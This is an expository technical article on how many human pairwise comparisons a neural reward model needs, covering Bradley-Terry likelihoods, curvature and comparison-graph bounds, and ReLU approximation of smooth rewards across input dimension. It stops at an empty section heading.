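# How many human comparisons a neural reward model needs: smoothness, intrinsic dimension and the rate of error

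## What does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a function, in current practice a neural network, that gives each input a single number. The input may be a prompt and a language model's response, or a robot's state and the action it took next. Outcomes that people like better should get higher numbers. Developers fit reward models to records of human choices, then use them in place of human judgement to train another AI system. How closely the fitted numbers match people's real preferences depends on how many choices the developers recorded, how smoothly the true reward varies from one input to the next, and how many dimensions the inputs effectively have.

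The need for a stand-in comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. In chess, a program can compute the reward from the rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave scrambling an egg as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, too many for a person to score by hand. So they showed people pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour, asked which clip was better, and fitted a network to the answers. The network then scored everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

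Most reward models are now used with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe, in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can also just pick the best of several candidate responses. For mathematics and some other tasks, an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. Comparisons matter most for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which have no such check.

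### Comparing and scoring

In seven experiments, people made fewer mistakes when they compared two items directly than when they gave each a number, so they evidently do not compare by scoring each item and subtracting. Scores can carry more information, since a score out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two options carries one bit and can be worked out from the scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments, which were run on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 participants, some of whom gave numbers while the others picked the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, people got 46% of the pairs wrong when they gave numbers and 17% when they compared. For the areas of circles, the figures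 were 18% and 6%. Comparing was faster and had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, though the gap was only 31% against 29% for product taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between people.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts who judged paintings under matched protocols also agreed with one another more closely when comparing than when scoring, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

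Comparisons carry less information than scores, but their lower noise can make up for it. For N items and n evenly spread judgements with Gaussian noise, Shah and colleagues proved that the best guaranteed squared error per item is of order N/n for both methods, with different constant factors. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which method gives the smaller error depends on the two noise levels and the range of the items' true values, and does not change as more judgements of both kinds are collected.

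### From choices to a likelihood

Getting numbers out of choices takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work of 1929 on playing strengths, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Write r(x) for the true reward of option x. Under the model, a person prefers x to x′ with probability

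P(x ≻ x′) = σ(r(x) − r(x′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ equals 1/2 when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as their difference grows. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which the formula is exact. Each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows the standard logistic distribution. Real choices can depart from the model, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

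Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards r(A) = 2, r(B) = 1 and r(C) = −1. The gap between A and B is 1, so people choose A over B with probability σ(1), about 0.73. They choose B over C with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and A over C with probability σ(3), about 0.95. The third probability follows from the other two because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

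Now suppose there are n recorded comparisons. In comparison i a person saw xᵢ and x′ᵢ; let yᵢ = 1 if the person chose xᵢ and yᵢ = 0 otherwise. If the choices are independent, a candidate reward function f gives the whole record the log-likelihood

ℓ(f) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)) ].

The second term uses the identity 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t). Maximum likelihood selects the f that maximises ℓ(f). Developers usually flip the sign and minimise a loss, which for a single comparison is −log σ(score of the chosen option − score of the other).

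Suppose f in the example is the true reward. The loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313, if the person picks A over B, and 1.313 if the person picks B. The average loss, weighted by how often each choice happens, is 0.582. It is above zero because the choice is partly random. A function that gives A and B equal scores has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whichever one the person picks. The true reward therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.11 per comparison, which is one reason a reward model needs many comparisons.

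This is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Write each input as a list of D coordinates and let f be linear, f(x) = w·x. Then f(x) − f(x′) = w·(x − x′), and ℓ is the objective of a logistic regression with x − x′ as its predictor and no intercept. Reward modelling keeps this objective but lets f range over a class of neural networks, a procedure called neural maximum likelihood. *OR Else* (2026) trains a small reward model of this kind on 8,000 pairs. A language model with frozen weights turns the prompt and response into 2,048 numbers, and a network with about a million adjustable weights turns those into a score.

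### Players and responses

Rating players is easier than training a reward model. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public arena where people compare chatbots' answers. It has 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which gives each chatbot over 26,000 matches on average. Each chatbot has its own separately fitted score, and there is enough data to estimate that score accurately.

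In reward modelling, responses take the place of players, and almost every response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give about N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The N/n formula for the error per item suggests the same shortage, although this case is outside the range where the formula holds. With n = N/2 the ratio is 2, and collecting more comparisons doesn't lower it, because each one adds two new responses with unknown scores.

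The failure is also visible in the likelihood. If x and x′ appear only in their one comparison with each other, and x won, then log σ(f(x) − f(x′)) is the only term that contains either score. This term keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Fang and colleagues state the general condition, which is a classical result of Ford's. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however you split the players into two groups, some player in each group has beaten a player in the other. A set of disjoint pairs fails this condition. Responses that nobody has compared yet would have no score, and these are the ones a reward model has to score.

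A reward model can learn without repeats of the same comparison because all the comparisons give information about one function r, provided that similar inputs have similar rewards. If 100 different comparisons each pair a response very close to A with one very close to B, and the reward barely changes over such small distances, they work almost like 100 repeats of A against B. With a reward gap of 1, about 73 of them favour A, give or take 4.4. The slope of σ at that gap is roughly 0.2, so an uncertainty of 0.044 in the probability becomes about 0.23 in the reward gap.

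If the reward could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring inputs, 100 comparisons would concern 100 unrelated differences in reward, and none would help predict the next comparison. The true reward therefore needs some regularity, though the kind can vary. Linearity is a very strong assumption. Smoothness, which is roughly how many bounded derivatives the true reward has, is a weaker one under which a neural network is still useful. Dimension also matters, because the more directions in which inputs can differ, the fewer comparisons fall close to any given pair.

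### What the choices leave open

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves the gaps at 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities don't change. For any constant c, the functions r and r + c give every possible record of comparisons the same likelihood, so no number of comparisons can determine c. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero before they trained on them.

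When both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, as is common for language models, the comparisons leave more freedom in the reward. Zhao proves that a different constant can be added for each prompt, because both responses receive the same constant and it cancels in the difference. A reward model could place every answer to a medical question five points above every answer to a coding question and fit the data no worse. The ranking of answers to one prompt would be unaffected, but a score of 6 on one prompt could not be compared with a 4 on another. Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt.

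### Measuring the error

A sensible measure of error has to fix the constant first, for example by requiring an average of zero (for each prompt, if all pairs are same-prompt pairs). Let r̂ be the fitted reward. The mean squared reward error is then

E[(r̂(x) − r(x))²],

where the average runs over inputs x from the data distribution. Suppose the fitted scores of A, B and C are 12.1, 10.7 and 9.2, against true rewards of 2, 1 and −1. The raw squared gaps average about 100, which looks dreadful. After both sets of scores move to an average of zero, the gaps are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, and the mean squared reward error over the three responses is 0.047.

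Two things keep this error above zero. First, the networks in the class may be too small or too rigid to reproduce the true reward. The approximation error, ε, is the largest gap over all inputs between the true reward and the closest network in the class. That network's mean squared error is therefore at most ε², and no amount of data changes ε. Second, there is estimation error because the number of comparisons is finite, so chance partly determines which of the networks that fit the data about equally well fits best. Enlarging the class lowers ε but increases the estimation error. Much of the theory consists of choosing the network size, for a given n, so that neither error dominates.

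Such an analysis gives a rate, meaning that the mean squared reward error falls at least as fast as a constant times n^(−a), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 2^(1/a) times as many comparisons.

| Exponent a | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error | Comparisons needed, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 160,000 |
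| 1/10 | 1,024 | 10,240,000 |

When rating a fixed set of N players, the exponent a is 1, because the error scales as N/n and so falls in proportion to 1/n. For reward models a is smaller, and it rises with the smoothness of the true reward and drops as the dimension of the inputs grows. A developer can use the rate to estimate how much a larger data set would help, but not how large the error is today, because the rate leaves out the constant factor.

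Preference data sets in published work range from the 8,000 pairs of *OR Else* to the roughly one million in the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model that Lambert describes. If the error follows the rate exactly, this 125-fold increase in n divides the error by 125 when a = 1, by about 11 when a = 1/2, and by 1.6 when a = 1/10.

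## When do accurate choice predictions give an accurate reward?

Maximum likelihood ranks networks by the probabilities they assign to the recorded choices, so more comparisons directly improve the fitted choice probabilities. The rewards become accurate only as far as those probabilities determine them. A network can predict almost every choice well and still have badly wrong rewards if the options in each pair differ so much in reward that the choice is nearly certain, or if too few comparisons link one part of the data to another.

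### Two measures of error in a choice probability

Let p be the true probability that a person chooses x over x′, and let q be the probability under the fitted reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is the expected rise in loss from predicting q when the truth is p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, giving A and B equal fitted scores raises the average loss from 0.582 to 0.693, so the divergence is 0.111. A bound on the excess loss is therefore also a bound on the average divergence. How fast that average falls with n depends on the size of the network class.

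The divergence has no upper limit, since log(p/q) grows without bound as q approaches zero. Sun and colleagues deal with this by capping the log ratio at a constant. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(p, q) = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²,

which never exceeds 2 and is never larger than the divergence. For A and B it is 0.057.

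### Curvature

Write u = r(x) − r(x′) for the true reward gap and v for the fitted one, so that p = σ(u) and q = σ(v). Let ψ(t) = log(1 + e^t), whose derivative is σ(t). If the fitted gap is t, the loss is ψ(t) − t when the person picks x and ψ(t) when the person picks x′. The expected loss is then ψ(t) − σ(u)t, and subtracting its value at t = u from its value at t = v gives

KL(p, q) = ψ(v) − ψ(u) − σ(u)(v − u).

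The right-hand side is the height of the curve ψ at v above its tangent line at u. By Taylor's theorem it equals ½σ′(z)(v − u)² for some z between u and v. The derivative σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) peaks at 1/4 when t = 0 and falls away on both sides. If the true and fitted rewards both have a range of at most R, then u, v and z all lie between −R and R, so σ′(z) is at least σ′(R). Hence

(v − u)² ≤ (2/σ′(R)) · KL(p, q).

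For large R, σ′(R) is about e^(−R), so the factor grows exponentially with the reward range.

| Reward gap R | Chance that the worse option wins | σ′(R) | 2/σ′(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 301 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 44,000 |

When two options have very different rewards, the size of the gap affects only how often people pick the worse one, which is rare. At a gap of 10 they pick it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 11 about once in 60,000. Estimating a gap of 11 when the true gap is 10 raises the expected loss by only 0.000017. Estimating a gap of 1 between two equally good options is an equally large error, but it raises the expected loss by 0.12, about 7,000 times as much.

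Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use the same argument for a wider family of choice models. Their constant is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over the possible reward gaps. They only consider gaps up to the largest reward, c, but the range should extend to 2c because rewards of c and −c are 2c apart. In their simulations, rewards run from −2 to 2, so gaps reach 4, where σ′ is 0.018, compared with 0.105 at a gap of 2.

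The factor also depends on how the proof gets from probabilities to rewards. Li and colleagues go from the Hellinger distance to the difference in probabilities, and then to the difference in rewards. For a choice between two options, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (p − q)² ≤ H², and the mean value theorem gives |v − u| = |p − q|/σ′(z) for some z between u and v. Together they give a factor of 1/σ′(R)², which is about 22,600 at R = 5. The Hellinger distance is nearly proportional to the difference between arcsin √p and arcsin √q, and using that difference instead of p − q gives (v − u)² ≤ 5H²/σ′(R), a factor of about 750 at R = 5. The change would make little difference to Li and colleagues' bound because they assume rewards between 0 and 1.

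All these inequalities use the curvature at the widest possible reward gap for every pair. If nearly all true and fitted gaps are below 1, the factor that actually applies is near 10, regardless of R. Sun and colleagues instead evaluate the curvature at a probability between the true and fitted ones, and conclude that people should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

That advice seems to conflict with another of their results, which favours comparing responses to different prompts because the reward gaps are then wider and people pick the better response more often. In their calculation for normally distributed rewards, a tenfold rise in the variance lifts the share of correct choices from 67% to 84%. Both results can hold because a near-certain choice shows which response is better but very little about how much better, and the mean squared reward error depends on the size of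 the gap.

### Fixing the constant

Accurate gaps still leave the constant c in r + c undetermined. Let e(x) = r̂(x) − r(x) be the error of the fitted reward at x, and draw x and x′ independently from the data distribution. Then

E[(e(x) − e(x′))²] = E[e(x)²] + E[e(x′)²] − 2E[e(x)]E[e(x′)] = 2 Var(e).

The variance of e is the mean squared reward error when both rewards are shifted to average zero. The mean squared error in differences is therefore twice the mean squared reward error, whatever constant the network learned. In the earlier example, the centred errors for A, B and C were 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, with a mean square of 0.047. Over all nine ordered draws of two responses, including those that pick the same response twice, the squared difference between their errors averages 0.093.

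Putting this together with the curvature bound gives

mean squared reward error ≤ E[KL]/σ′(R).

When each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the identity holds within each prompt, provided that the two responses are drawn independently given the prompt. It then bounds the error after centring within each prompt.

Centring is a convention and needs no extra data. In Luo and colleagues' version, every state has the same finite list of actions, and both the true reward and the network must sum to zero over that list in each state. Shifting any reward function to meet this condition doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the condition gives no information about how one state compares with another. It also suits a short list of actions better than free text, where nobody can add up the rewards of every possible response to a prompt.

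Li and colleagues get the constant from the data by adding a reference option with a known reward of zero to every comparison. A person picks x, x′ or the reference with probabilities proportional to e^(r(x)), e^(r(x′)) and 1. If x has a reward of 1 and x′ has a reward of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. After fitting, Li and colleagues subtract the network's score for the reference from all its other scores, which puts every state on one scale.

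Most preference records lack the data this requires, because the annotator must be able to reject both options in favour of something of known value. Li and colleagues liken choosing the reference to a rater making an error, but rater errors need not follow the formula. Using the reference as an anchor also depends on a small reward range. With rewards between 0 and 1, people pick the reference at least 15% of the time. With rewards of 9 and 10, they would pick it about once in 30,000 comparisons, so the level of the rewards would be as hard to learn as any other large gap.

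In the second step of proving their reward bound, Li and colleagues state that the squared reward errors are at most 20 times the squared total difference in choice probabilities. A calculation for two options with rewards near 1 shows that the factor must be at least 29. This doesn't change the rate, which doesn't depend on the value of the constant.

### Which options the comparisons link

The factor of two relies on x and x′ being independent draws. It fails when annotators compare medical answers only with medical answers and coding answers only with coding answers, because the comparisons then determine each group's rewards only up to a separate additive constant.

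For a finite set of N options, the comparison graph describes what the data can settle. Each option is a node, and an edge joins two options that someone has compared. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between options i and j, out of n in total. The Laplacian Λ of the graph is an N-by-N matrix. Its diagonal entry for option i is the share of comparisons that involve i, and its entry for i and j is −nᵢⱼ/n. If the fitted rewards have errors e₁, …, e_N, then

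eᵀΛe = Σᵢ<ⱼ (nᵢⱼ/n)(eᵢ − eⱼ)²,

which is the mean squared error in differences over the recorded comparisons. The spectral gap λ₂ is the smallest value that eᵀΛe/Σeᵢ² can take when the errors add up to zero. It follows that

Σeᵢ² ≤ eᵀΛe/λ₂.

A spectral gap of zero means that the graph falls into separate pieces, with a free constant in each.

For example, annotators might compare four options, A to D, with the comparisons split evenly over the chain A–B, B–C, C–D. If the reward errors are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the difference between each compared pair is off by 0.2. The mean squared error in differences is then 0.04, but the squared reward errors add up to 0.20, five times as much. The errors in the three differences have the same sign, so they add up to an error of 0.6 in the difference between A and D. In the complete graph, where annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the same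 reward errors give a mean squared error in differences of 0.133, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The spectral gaps are 0.195 for the chain and 0.667 for the complete graph, so the largest possible ratios are 5.1 and 1.5.

An uneven chain is much worse. Luo and colleagues give an example with t comparisons of A with B, t of B with C, and one of C with D. If t = 500, then n = 1,001, and an error of e in the reward of D relative to the other three adds only e²/1,001 to the mean squared error in differences. After centring, the errors are −e/4 three times and 3e/4 once, and their squares add up to 0.75e². This sum is about 750 times the mean squared error in differences. In general the ratio is about 3(2t + 1)/4, half the value that Luo and colleagues print, and it grows in proportion to n. The average excess loss stays small because only one of the 1,001 comparisons involves D.

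To rule this out, Luo and colleagues assume that λ₂ stays above a fixed positive number as the data grow. Their bound on the reward error then divides by the product of this number and the curvature constant. However, the counts nᵢⱼ pool comparisons from all states, and the proof applies the pooled shares at every state. If annotators compared A with B only on medical prompts and B with C only on coding prompts, the pooled graph would be connected even though no comparison on medical prompts involved C.

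The graph's topology matters more as N grows. For evenly used edges, Luo and colleagues cite the journal version of *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, whose bounds depend on topology. The spectral gap is of order 1/N for a complete graph and for a star, in which annotators compare every option with one hub. For a chain or a ring, it is of order 1/N³. With 100 options, the worst-case mean squared reward error for the complete graph is half the mean squared error in differences, the same as for independent draws. For the chain, it is about 1,000 times the mean squared error in differences. Li and colleagues' reference option acts as the hub of a star because it takes part in every comparison, so they need no separate assumption about coverage.

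Most preference data for language models form a very poor graph of this kind, because the pairs are disjoint and the spectral gap is therefore zero. For a reward model, the same inequality must hold for functions, meaning that the mean squared error in differences over pairs of the kind recorded controls the variance of e.

Accurate choice predictions give an accurate reward if, in some share s of the pairs, both items are drawn independently from the whole data distribution. The remaining pairs can arise in any way. The independent pairs alone contribute 2s·Var(e) to the mean squared error in differences, so the mean squared reward error is at most 1/(2s) times the error in differences. If one pair in ten is drawn this way, the factor is 5. A modest share of cross-prompt comparisons would therefore be enough for a developer who wants scores that are comparable across prompts.

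### Curvature and coverage together

The spectral gap describes the worst direction of error in the whole graph, but a particular pair of options may be much easier to compare. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each edge is a wire. The conductance of the wire between i and j is the number of comparisons between them times σ′ at their true reward gap. The effective resistance between two options is the total resistance between them when current can flow along every path in the network.

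Their bound on the error of an estimated gap has two terms. The first grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two options. The second is a remainder of order e^R(log N)²/λ₂, where λ₂ is the spectral gap of the network with conductances computed from counts instead of shares. When the remainder is small enough relative to the first term, the estimated gap is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance.

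Comparisons between options with close rewards can be chained to measure a wide gap, because resistances in series add up. Suppose eleven options have rewards 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. With n direct comparisons of the two extremes, the variance of the estimated gap is about 22,000/n. If the same n comparisons are spread evenly over the ten neighbouring pairs, each link has a conductance of 0.197n/10 and thus a resistance of about 51/n, so the variance for the whole chain is about 509/n. A standard error of 0.2 therefore takes about 550,000 direct comparisons or 12,700 comparisons of neighbours. A chain is a poor layout for options with similar rewards, but here comparing the extremes directly takes about 43 times as many comparisons.

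Earlier results for large N mostly assumed that comparisons were spread fairly evenly over the options. Han and colleagues allow some pairs to be far more common than others. If each pair appears in the data with probability at least p_min, and N·p_min grows faster than (log N)², then all the estimated gaps converge to the true ones as N grows.

The remainder term sometimes reflects a real bias. In one example, two options are each compared L times with every one of the other N − 2 options. As N grows, the random error in the estimated gap between their scores vanishes, but a bias of 3/(4L) remains. These results concern a fixed set of options, each with its own fitted score, so they do not transfer directly to a network that scores unseen responses.

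### Attempts to remove the exponential factor

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, removed the exponential dependence on R for a different goal, training a good policy online. Here, a language model keeps generating new pairs of responses, people judge them, and the model trains on the judgments. Earlier guarantees for this setting needed a number of comparisons exponential in R, which Chen and colleagues attribute to dividing the error in a choice probability by σ′ at the reward gap. They point out that many algorithms take the second response in each pair from a weak reference model. That response loses nearly every time, so the comparison provides little information about how good the first response is.

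Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps one opponent for a fixed interval and then replaces it with the policy trained during that interval. The proof relies on the reward gap between a response y and its opponent y′ being at most 1, so that y beats y′ at most 73% of the time and the best response y* can still win noticeably more often. Chen and colleagues show that the reward of y is then below that of y* by at most 20R times the difference between their probabilities of beating y′. The number of comparisons the whole algorithm needs is polynomial in R. The guarantee covers the quality of the policy's responses but does not bound the mean squared reward error, which also counts bad responses that a good policy would never give.

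Other work reduces the dependence on the reward scale by tracking curvature separately for each pair. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) reviews guarantees for dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. It identifies the use of worst-case curvature as a common source of poor dependence on the reward scale, and describes work on logistic models that reduces this dependence by weighting each observation by its own derivative.

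Some recent bounds do not address this problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, where σ′ is at least 0.197. The exponential factor in its bounds comes from the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy. Han and colleagues assume a bounded reward range and keep a factor of e^R in their error bound, although the variance in their normal approximation depends only on the curvature at the reward gaps between the responses people compared.

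The pairs in a fixed data set determine how much of the exponential factor can be avoided. Most of it can be avoided when comparisons between options with similar rewards link the whole range of rewards, as in the chain of eleven options. No estimator can avoid it if the only comparisons are between two options 10 points apart and nothing else ties their rewards together. In 1,000 such comparisons, the better option has a 96% chance of winning every time. If it does, a gap of 12 fits the results slightly better than the true gap of 10.

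## How large a network does a smooth reward need?

The approximation error ε, which more comparisons cannot reduce, depends on the size of the networks, the smoothness β of the true reward and the dimension d of its inputs. We assume for now that the inputs fill the whole cube [0,1]^d. Far smaller networks can be enough when the inputs occupy only a low-dimensional part of the cube.

### Hölder smoothness

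For β between 0 and 1, a reward r has Hölder smoothness β if some constant K satisfies

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖^β

for all inputs x and x′. For β above 1, the condition moves to the derivatives. Let k be the largest integer strictly below β. All partial derivatives of r up to order k must exist and stay below K in size, and each derivative g of order k must satisfy |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖^(β−k).

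| β | Example on [0,1] | Effect of a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | √x | The value can change by 0.1 |
| 1 | \|x − ½\| | The value changes by at most 0.01 |
| 2 | (x − ½)\|x − ½\| | The value strays from the tangent line by at most 0.0001 |

The first function is infinitely steep at zero, the second has a kink, and the third has a continuous slope with a kink in it.

For text, smoothness depends on both the reward and the embedding, the function that maps each prompt and response to a point in [0,1]^d. Sun and colleagues assume that the embedding is known and that the reward depends on the text only through this point. The reward is then smooth if texts with nearby embeddings have similar rewards. This is plausible for a response and a close paraphrase of it, but doubtful for arithmetic. Changing "17 × 24 = 408" to "17 × 24 = 409" makes the answer wrong, but the two embeddings may be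 almost the same. If they are 0.01 apart and the reward falls by 5, then for β = 1 the constant K must be at least 500. An embedding that placed right and wrong answers far apart would allow a much smaller K.

### Building a smooth function from ReLU units

A ReLU unit computes t, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs (t)₊ = max(0, t). A network arranges these units in layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of units in the largest layer. The network's output is piecewise linear in its input, so it must approximate curves with many short straight pieces. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how to do this efficiently for any smooth function.

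We divide the cube into h^(−d) cells of side h. In each cell, we approximate r by its Taylor polynomial of degree k around a point a in that cell. For β up to 1, this polynomial is the constant r(a). For β = 2, it is the tangent plane r(a) + ∇r(a)·(x − a). In one dimension, the error of the tangent line is the integral of r′(t) − r′(a) from a to x. The slope changes by at most K|t − a| between a and t, so the error is at most K(x − a)²/2. In general, the error within a cell is at most a constant times Kh^β.

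The network now has to evaluate these polynomials, which takes multiplication. It can get products from squares, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and squares from a sawtooth. On [0,1], two units compute the tooth g(x) = 2(x)₊ − 4(x − ½)₊, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output of g into another copy of g doubles the number of teeth. Write g_s for the result of s applications. Then

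x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m,

with an error of at most 4^(−m−1). Ten applications bring the error down to 0.00000024. The approximation then joins 1,025 points on the curve by straight lines, and a network with one hidden layer would need about a thousand units to draw the same lines. The deep network needs about ten layers of a few units each.

Each polynomial should count only near its own cell. A ReLU network is continuous and can't switch a polynomial on and off abruptly, so Yarotsky uses overlapping bumps. The function

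ψ(t) = (t + 2)₊ − (t + 1)₊ − (t − 1)₊ + (t − 2)₊

equals 1 for t between −1 and 1 and slopes down to 0 at −2 and 2. For a grid point c, the product of ψ(3(xᵢ − cᵢ)/h) over the d coordinates is a bump around c, and the bumps around all the grid points add up to 1 everywhere. The network multiplies each bump by the Taylor polynomial at its grid point and adds the results. At any x, this is a weighted average of the polynomials from nearby grid points. All of them are accurate at x, so the average is too.

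### Counting the weights

To reach an error of ε, Kh^β must be about ε, so h is about (ε/K)^(1/β) and there are about (K/ε)^(d/β) cells. Each cell needs a fixed number of Taylor coefficients, and each multiplication takes a number of weights proportional to log(1/ε). With K fixed, the network therefore has ε^(−d/β) nonzero weights, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on d and β. Yarotsky's theorem gives this count for whole-number β, with a depth of order log(1/ε). *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) removed the logarithm from the number of weights by building the multiplication part once and sharing it among all the cells.

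The required network size also depends on the constant K. In the arithmetic example, K = 500 and β = 1, so with d = 4 the network needs 500⁴ (about 60 billion) times as many cells as it would with K = 1.

A much smaller network of modest depth cannot approximate every smooth reward to within ε, as a counting argument shows. Some smooth rewards are zero except for a small bump in some of the cells. Smoothness limits the height of the bumps to about Kh^β, and each cell can have a bump or not, which gives 2^(h^(−d)) different rewards. If a network's error is at most a third of the bump height, its output shows which cells have bumps. To represent all of these rewards, the weights must therefore hold at least h^(−d) bits, which is again of order ε^(−d/β).

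Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a version of this limit for networks whose weights all lie between −1 and 1. For some rewards of smoothness β, such a network can reach error ε only if W·L is at least of order ε^(−d/β)/log(1/ε), where W is the number of nonzero weights and L is the depth. The proof shows that if smaller networks were enough, fitting them to noisy data would beat the minimax rate, the fastest rate that any estimator can guarantee.

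### The curse of dimensionality

If β = 2, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, each cell has a side of about 0.32, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each axis then needs only about three cells, but the total number of cells is 10^(d/2).

| Dimension d | Weights, of order ε^(−d/2) | Factor by which they grow when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 100 | 10^50 | 10^15 |

This exponential growth, called the curse of dimensionality, affects the data as well as the network. A million comparisons involve at most two million inputs, so they leave nearly all of 10^50 cells empty. The reward model in *OR Else* has 2,048 input coordinates, so by this formula it would need 10^1024 weights instead of about a million.

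More smoothness helps less than the exponent suggests. With d = 100, raising β from 2 to 20 cuts the number of cells from 10^50 to 100,000, but each cell then needs a polynomial of degree 19 in 100 variables, which has about 5 × 10^21 coefficients.

This count applies to the worst reward of a given smoothness, and rewards with more structure can be much easier to approximate. Schmidt-Hieber studies functions built by composing simpler ones that each depend on few variables. Suppose the reward is a sum of 100 functions, one for each coordinate, all with β = 2 and K = 1. If each function is approximated to within 0.001, the sum is accurate to within 0.1. Each function needs about 32 intervals, so the total is around 3,200 instead of 10^50.

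Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, describe another exception, which Barron found in 1993. It covers functions built from waves whose amplitudes, each multiplied by its wave's frequency, add up to a finite number B. One hidden layer of about m units then achieves a mean squared error of at most 4ρ²B²/m on a ball of radius ρ. The exponent of m doesn't depend on d, although B can grow with d. Nobody knows in advance whether human preferences have either kind of structure in the coordinates an embedding supplies.

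### What the theorems guarantee

Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem gives explicit constants and keeps every weight between −1 and 1. Let J be roughly the number of cells and let m set the accuracy of multiplication. For large enough J there is a network with error at most

K·3^β·J^(−β/d) + (2K + 1)(1 + d² + β²)·6^d·J·2^(−m)

and at most 141(d + β + 1)^(d+3)·J·(m + 6) nonzero weights. The first term is the Taylor error. The second comes from inexact multiplication and halves each time m goes up by one, so m needs to grow only logarithmically.

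These constants are enormous. For d = 4, β = 2, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, J = 10,000 and m = 37 are enough. The theorem then allows 134 hidden layers and up to 50 trillion nonzero weights, compared with 100 from the simple count. The theorem shows how the required size grows as ε shrinks, but a developer couldn't use it to choose a network.

Luo and colleagues use a bound in terms of width and depth. For any positive whole numbers M₁ and M₂, they take a network whose width is proportional to M₁ and whose depth is proportional to M₂, apart from logarithms. Its error is at most a constant times

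(M₁M₂)^(−2β/d).

The result is stated as a loss in log-likelihood, but the proof bounds the error in the reward first. For β = 2, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, M₁M₂ would have to be 316 without the constant. With the printed constant and K = 1, the product has to be about 3 × 10^15, and the narrowest network the formula allows is about a million units wide.

Their constants are still a considerable improvement, because for fixed β they grow only as a power of d. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar theorem, but its constants grow exponentially with d. For β = 2 and d = 10, the narrowest network in that theorem is about 185 billion units wide.

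### Why very deep networks need fewer weights

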